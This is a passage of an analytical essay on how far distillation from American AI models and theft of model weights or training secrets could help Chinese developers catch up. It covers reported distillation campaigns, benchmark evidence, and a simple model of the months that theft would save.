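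The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (26.7%), and the fine-tuned one solved 15 (50.0%). The fine-tuned model solved 17 (56.7%), one fewer than its teacher, when the software added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from finishing early. Training on all 59,000 examples brought little further improvement, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results.

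Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. The student must have learned mainly how to work through a problem at length, as Llama did in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, where wrong solutions helped as much as right ones. This worked because Alibaba had already taught Qwen most of the mathematics it needed. The seven GPU-hours also exclude the work of producing and sorting the 59,000 solutions.

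Epoch AI has tried to use results like these to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Judged by MATH, R1's distilled models needed at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute to reach their scores, but judged by GPQA, they needed only several times less. For a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses from evidence it calls patchy that distillation cuts the compute a company needs several-fold, and it doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold.

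### What outputs leave out

Skills transferred unevenly from R1 to its distilled models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH-500, well above GPT-4o's 74.6%, but only 33.8% on GPQA's science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would score 25%. Larger distilled models did better on GPQA. The best was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, at 65.2%, although it did slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME. All the distilled models were trained on the same examples, so the difference came from their base models.

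Longer reasoning does not make up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that when several models reasoned for longer on *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini both made up more answers. A student model that has learned to reason from a better model will therefore still lack much of the better model's factual knowledge.

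A distiller could ask the teacher for facts directly, but it would have to think of the questions, and the text it collected would be small by pretraining standards. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, almost 150 times as many.

Distillation produces a different network that imitates the teacher on the kinds of task for which the distiller collected outputs. The distiller does not get the teacher's weights, so it cannot run the original on its own chips or train it further.

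### Allegations by American companies and agencies

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a letter in June in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers further cases, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures. All the numbers below are Anthropic's allegations.

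| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
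| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they should not be added together. The later one averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and DeepSeek's July figure averages almost 900,000.

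According to Anthropic, the three companies it named in February used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning on many kinds of tasks and used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot focused on coding, tool use and computer use, and later on Claude's reasoning. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

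Anthropic attributes each of these three campaigns with high confidence, citing technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also competes with the accused companies and supports chip export controls, which it says distillation undermines. The allegations may still be true, but these are reasons to want independent evidence.

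The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. If MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges, each averaged about 7,700 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.2 billion tokens, about a quarter of the text it used to fine-tune R1, and Alibaba's 151 million would contain more than a trillion. But s1 improved greatly after training on 1,000 well-chosen examples, and adding 58,000 more barely helped. The companies may also have used some of the exchanges for testing or for cleaning up data they already had.

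OpenAI's complaints go back further. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI also sent a memo to the House select committee on China in February 2026, which Yusuf Mahmood cites in his written testimony to the committee. Google has reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

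The US government has taken up these complaints. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai by name. They alleged that Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). They also called distillation the core of the companies' development, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies have intelligence that AI companies lack, but they may have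 relied partly on what those companies told them.

### DeepSeek's denial and other replies

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

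DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, the month before o1-preview, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's post-trained version. On AIME 2025, which took place after all this training data was collected, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

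DeepSeek's denial is credible about R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, V3's pretraining data ended before o1 appeared, and other researchers have since made DeepSeek's reinforcement learning work on other models. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere, for example to teach V3 to follow instructions. The denial also came before Anthropic's allegations, which concern later work.

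The other companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported them. According to EconoTimes, China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound" and accused the US of pursuing an AI monopoly.

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described translating about 5,000 answers from o1 and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for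 smaller Qwen models.

These documents confirm, independently of the American companies' claims, that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. They do not confirm the scale that Anthropic alleges, and several of the examples involve older teacher models and academic projects. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

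### How much of the catching up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their own account. They disagree about how much Chinese capability is, in tilmanr and Schaeffer's terms, home-grown and how much is derived from the United States.

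*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is oversold. In Beren's view, text from frontier models is a very efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, especially during mid-training, but it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Beren therefore doubts that Chinese companies' progress would stop or slow substantially if they lost access to frontier models.

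Lambert takes a position between these. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A company without its own training process for a skill can improve enormously by distilling from the leader in that area, but most distillation is more mundane and uses a model to process or refine existing data. Epoch AI also cites his view that a model that must reason in many different environments usually needs to learn from its own trial and error. If so, distillers would still have to run reinforcement learning at scale.

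Distillation could save a follower a little over five months. This rough estimate assumes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, and that effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, which gives log 3 / log 11.5 ≈ 0.45 years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 about six months sooner than its compute would suggest. Distillation could explain most of that difference, but more efficient training or unusually good scores on public tests could explain it equally well.

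The claim that distillation is the main cause is least plausible for pretraining. V3's savings came from its mixture-of-experts design and from software that kept the chips busy, neither of which DeepSeek could have learned from a chatbot's answers. The claim is more plausible for coding and tool use, the skills that Anthropic says most of the companies were after, because American models set the standard in those areas and building the training environments from scratch is slow.

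### What tighter restrictions could reveal

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, in early results, new safeguards had cut both the data distillers could harvest and the reasoning they extracted by 90% to 99%. If these figures hold up and other American companies do the same, the next Chinese models will show how much their developers depended on American models' outputs.

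If those models narrowed the gap mainly through distillation, they should fall further behind, starting with coding and tool use. If they narrowed it mainly through Chinese engineering, the lag should stay about the same once the companies have adjusted. Models released in late 2026 cannot show which explanation is right, because their developers can still train on data they collected before the restrictions. The first informative releases are likely to come in 2027.

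Even then, other changes will complicate the comparison. Anthropic's figures cover only its own service, so they would not show whether distillers had switched to another company's model or to open-weight models, including their own. In November the US also announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could slow Chinese developers whether or not they had relied on distillation.

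Pretraining loss could help to separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of losing access to Claude's outputs. A chip shortage would hold back both base models and post-training, whereas losing access to the outputs would mostly affect post-training. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their base models, so outsiders can measure those models' loss on fresh text. If that loss keeps falling at the usual rate while scores for coding and tool use stall, losing access to Claude is the more likely explanation. If progress on both stalls together, a chip shortage is more likely.

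## Which components only theft would provide

Distillation gives a rival a model that imitates the leader's, whereas theft gives it the leader's own files. The rival could get a few of these files only by stealing them. It could later build, buy or download equivalents of the rest, so stealing those saves it time and money. Guarding the files therefore keeps those few from the rival permanently and delays it in replacing the rest by anywhere from weeks to years.

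### The components one by one

The times and costs in this table come mostly from DeepSeek, one of the most capable followers. Other companies would probably need longer.

| Component | Published? | Can a rival distil it? | Can a rival rebuild it? | What only theft provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, for open models | No | At once, from a published design | The leader's unpublished design choices |
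| Reinforcement learning method | Mostly | No, but distilled reasoning can replace some of the training | Within months; R1's added training cost $294,000 | Unpublished refinements |
| Training environments | How to build them, but seldom the tasks | Partly, by having the leader's model write and grade tasks | Within a year; cost undisclosed | The leader's own tasks and graders |
| Pretraining data | Methods and a few whole datasets | Only a small fraction | A substitute, yes; time and cost undisclosed | The exact mix and any private text |
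| Training code and know-how | In part | No | Weeks to years, depending on the technique | The exact code and the record of what failed |
| Base weights | Open-weight models only | No | About 7 to 21 months for GPT-4's generation; from $5 million to almost $1 billion a run | The leader's own base model |
| Final weights | Open-weight models only | Partly | Two to ten months for similar scores | The exact model |
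| Unreleased models | No | Not before release | Usually after release, sometimes in parallel | Use of the model before release |

A rival seldom needs the leader's exact architecture, because DeepSeek and others have published designs that work well. RAND (2024) considers architecture harder to guard than weights, since it is a small amount of information that many of a developer's researchers and engineers have to know. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, outsiders may also be able to work out part of a closed model's design from its outputs and response times.

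Stealing the reinforcement learning method would also give a thief mainly refinements that the owner had kept secret. The leader's tasks and graders would be more useful, although DeepSeek built a large collection of its own within a year of releasing R1.

RAND notes that developers often collect pretraining data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, who can sell to others too, so a rival could get much of it without theft. Only theft would give a rival the developer's records of how customers use its products, though a rival with a popular product collects its own records.

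Training know-how is harder to price. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief with the code and notes could skip many of the failed experiments but would still have to buy chips.

Outsiders usually cannot query a leader's base model, because customers get only the finished product. A rival therefore has to pretrain its own base, start from a weaker open-weight one or steal one. Brundage gives this as a reason to guard weights even if distillation works well, since a rival may still want to steal the model itself when the quality of the base matters. Stealing the final weights would provide most of the benefit of having the base model, because they contain what the model learned in pretraining as well as afterwards.

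A rival can match a released model's scores later, but it will never produce the same network on its own. This makes no difference in most uses. Brundage mentions models trained on very sensitive data as an exception. Banerjee adds that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when asked. A reader of his post doubts that current models are trained on such documents, and OpenAI keeps at least a sample of its own code out of its training data.

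Outsiders cannot normally distil a model before its release, but an accidental leak of access can make it possible. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, mentions a US government employee who inadvertently exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Someone with that access could have collected the models' outputs without taking any weights.

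### What a thief could do with the weights

There is no publicly known case of a rival stealing a frontier model and using it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Those weights spread publicly, so the leaks are weak evidence of what a government would gain by keeping a stolen model to itself.

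Running a model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while in 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

Running one copy also takes modest hardware. A stolen model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That would fill the memory of 70 H100s, and the thief would need somewhat more GPUs to run it. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a seventh as many parameters.

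A thief could also use its own data to train the model further. Customers of a closed model can at most fine-tune it through the developer's service and under its rules.

Having the weights also removes the usual limits on distillation. The thief can see the model's full reasoning and the probability of every possible next token, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article by Christopher Covino and Delaney, warns that Chinese developers could distil stolen models into smaller and cheaper ones. This would partly make up for a shortage of chips, since small models need less computing power to run.

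The developer's safeguards would not restrict a thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many are part of the weights, so someone with the weights could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Other safeguards, such as monitoring customers' requests, work only on the developer's own service. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves lack developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

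How much danger a stolen model adds depends on what people can already do with open-weight models, whose safeguards they can also remove. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Open models trail the leaders by six or seven months, so a stolen frontier model would add whatever cyber capability the leaders have gained in that time.

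### What the weights leave out

Banerjee thinks stolen weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model. Even the architecture may take some work to figure out. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guesses that a thief with only a list of named weights would need from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. The same participant recalls that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper and a faulty implementation. But several people in the thread expect that anyone able to steal the weights could also steal some of the code, which would make the task much easier.

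The thief also doesn't get the successor that the developer goes on to train. A stolen training technique would stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Someone who had stolen the idea before it was published would have gained no working model, but could have used it to improve every later model they trained.

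Stealing the weights also doesn't provide the chips needed to run the model. According to Banerjee, a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The number of chips a government has also limits what it can do with a model at home. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the US could still run about nine times as many as China.

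The US advantage could be larger once both countries set compute aside for research. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each uses 0.5 for research. The US then has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

### Whether open models make theft pointless

Critics of heavy spending on weight security point to the quality of models that anyone can download. Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that Kimi K3 showed open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with proprietary ones. Banerjee doubts for this reason that stolen weights are worth much, but still thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for them.

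In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett goes further and calls RAND's advice useless in practice. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under severe restrictions. People copied the code anyway, and the open-source system Linux eventually displaced most versions of Unix. He concludes that developers should publish widely and stay ahead by innovating faster.

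But by Muffett's own dates, about 20 years passed before Linux became a credible replacement. Programmers could also write an operating system on ordinary computers, whereas someone has to pay for a large pretraining run before anyone can download the resulting model. His argument works best for models that an open-weight release will soon match. RAND accepts part of his argument, since it sees no value in guarding copies of a model that the developer has already made public.

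RAND's own case for protecting weights is that they are the product of everything the developer spent on compute, data and research, and a thief can use them without repeating any of that spending. RAND also argues that weights are easier to guard than ideas, because the files are very large and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights.

The strongest followers have measured lags of months, shorter than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that *AI Security Priorities* warns theft could wipe out. A country with no frontier developer might be years behind on its own, but it can download an open-weight model, so theft would save it only the months by which that model trails the frontier. A saving of years would become more plausible if the best followers stopped publishing their weights, or if the leaders' recent pretraining gains proved much slower to copy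 than earlier ones.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight through distillation, stolen weights or copied secrets. He also thinks the lead in research matters less than the lead in compute, which a thief cannot copy. Both claims can be true, because theft could erase the US lead of a few months in model quality and leave its lead in chips intact. Parrack suggests that the US has room to slow its research somewhat and use the time to improve security.

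### Unreleased models

The argument from open models does not cover models the public has never seen. Acharya and Delaney point out in AI Frontiers that a country that steals a model after its release remains a follower, because the developer has usually moved on to a newer one. To catch up, it would have to steal a model soon after training. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, they say the industry's current security is probably inadequate against governments that might try. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, calls undisclosed models a loophole in American policy.

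How much a thief would gain depends on how long developers keep models to themselves. That period was more than six months for GPT-4 and about three months for some later models.

AI Frontiers expects companies to hold back models that speed up AI research, since selling access would help their competitors. Such a model is also Banerjee's exception, and his example is a future system that makes its owner's research five times as fast.

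Even then, theft mostly gives rivals early access to a capability they would eventually reach. Without theft, they could not recover the research they would have done with that capability in the meantime.

### Weights or training secrets

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that training secrets needed protection sooner than weights. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would do little for China, but that the secrets American companies would develop over the following years could be worth as much as 10 or 100 times the compute.

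He expected weights to become important. His greatest worry was that China might steal a model able to automate AI research, which could eliminate any American lead. His view therefore gets closer to RAND's as models take on more research.

The value of stolen secrets can be estimated from how far behind the rival's methods are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress roughly triples effective compute each year. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American leaders in software efficiency. Stealing all the leaders' methods would then have been equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute (3^0.5). For the secrets to be worth a factor of ten, DeepSeek would have had to be about 2.1 years behind (log 10 / log 3).

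These figures suggest Aschenbrenner's tenfold estimate was too high for early 2025. It might be more accurate now if the leaders' recent gains in pretraining come from methods their rivals have not found.

He also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. Chinese models have since stayed within months of the American ones. Leaks could explain that, but so could published research, distillation and China's own engineering.

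Brundage accepts that secrets are valuable but thinks protecting most of them would cost too much. Employees change jobs, and they can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. He would concentrate on protecting weights, partly because a secret becomes useful only when someone uses chips to train or run a model with it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the chips to use a stolen recipe could still sell it to someone who has them.

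*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares stealing 1 kilobyte of important ideas a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. Dean puts the size ratio at around a million, but on those figures it is two billion.

Aschenbrenner mainly asks which loss would hurt more, while Brundage mainly asks which loss a company can realistically prevent. A developer could agree with both and spend most of its security budget on protecting weights, even though its best ideas might help a well-equipped rival for longer than the weights would.

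### A model of the time saved

A rival gets a capability through theft or by rebuilding it, whichever comes first. Counting from a model's release leaves out any earlier theft, so the formulas below count in months from the day the developer finishes the model. Let:

- I be the number of months before release
- L be the number of months from release until the rival has rebuilt the capability
- T be the month in which the rival could steal the weights
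- D be the theft delay, the number of months by which security postpones the theft

The formulas are:

time saved by theft = I + L − T, or zero if this is negative

time that security takes away from the thief = the smaller of D and the time saved by theft

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose a developer finishes a model at month 0 and releases it at month 3, and a rival matches it at month 6. Stealing the model at month 1 would save the rival five months. Delaying the theft by two months would reduce the saving to three months. Delaying it by 12 months would eliminate the saving, but the last seven months of delay would achieve nothing, because the rival would have rebuilt the capability by month 6.

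The next table assumes that a rival needs three months after release to rebuild a gain from post-training and 15 months to rebuild one from pretraining. The theft happens at month 1 in every case.

| Source of the gain | Months before release | Month the rival matches it | Months saved by theft | Taken away by a 2-month delay | Taken away by a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
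| Post-training | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Post-training | 9 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Pretraining | 1 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Pretraining | 3 | 18 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 24 | 23 | 2 | 12 |

A two-month delay sets the thief back two months in every row, so the case for a short delay does not depend on which stage of training produced the gain. Dean defines weight security by this kind of delay. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping attackers of a certain strength from taking its weights in under two months.

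When a company is deciding whether to pay for a much longer delay, it matters whether the gain came from post-training or pretraining. If the company releases a post-training gain after one month, 12 months of protection achieve no more than three months would. For a pretraining gain, all 12 months of protection are useful. In both cases, keeping the model private for six more months adds six months to the value of stealing it, so the critics' argument is weakest for unreleased models.

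Most new models combine several gains. Suppose a developer improves both pretraining and post-training and releases the model at month 3. A rival has similar reasoning training by month 6 but doesn't have an equally good base model until month 18. If the rival needs both to match the whole model, theft at month 1 saves it 17 months, rather than the five it would save if it needed only the reasoning training. Between months 6 and 18, the rival could truthfully say it had copied the leader's reasoning method, but its model would still be worse.

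The formula can overstate the value of theft because it assumes that the rival starts rebuilding at release. DeepSeek had developed part of its method before o1 appeared. If a rival were going to reach the capability at month 6 whatever the leader did, theft at month 1 would save five months, even if the leader kept its model private for nine months. A thief may also need time to get the model running, which reduces the saving by the same amount. For a country that cannot build frontier models itself, L is the time until someone else publishes equivalent weights.

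If security lowers the chance of a successful theft from 40% to 10%, the expected effect of theft falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 months in the five-month case and 0.3 × 17 = 5.1 months in the 17-month case.

The model also assigns every month the same value. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* cautions that two months of information could represent far more progress during a period of rapid AI-driven research. If the stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's research during the five months it saves, the thief does ten months' worth of work, five more than it would have done otherwise. With Banerjee's fivefold speedup, it would do 25 months' worth, or 20 more.

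Those sums are probably too high for a thief with few chips, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. The developer has also had the same model since month 0 and may have more chips to run it on. Theft at month 1 would therefore cut the developer's lead to about a month but not necessarily reverse it. AI Frontiers warns that China could then overtake the US by building data centres and power stations faster. Aschenbrenner objects to relying on a narrow lead, because a country one or two years ahead has time to make its most powerful systems safe, while one only a month or two ahead would feel pressure to skip that work.
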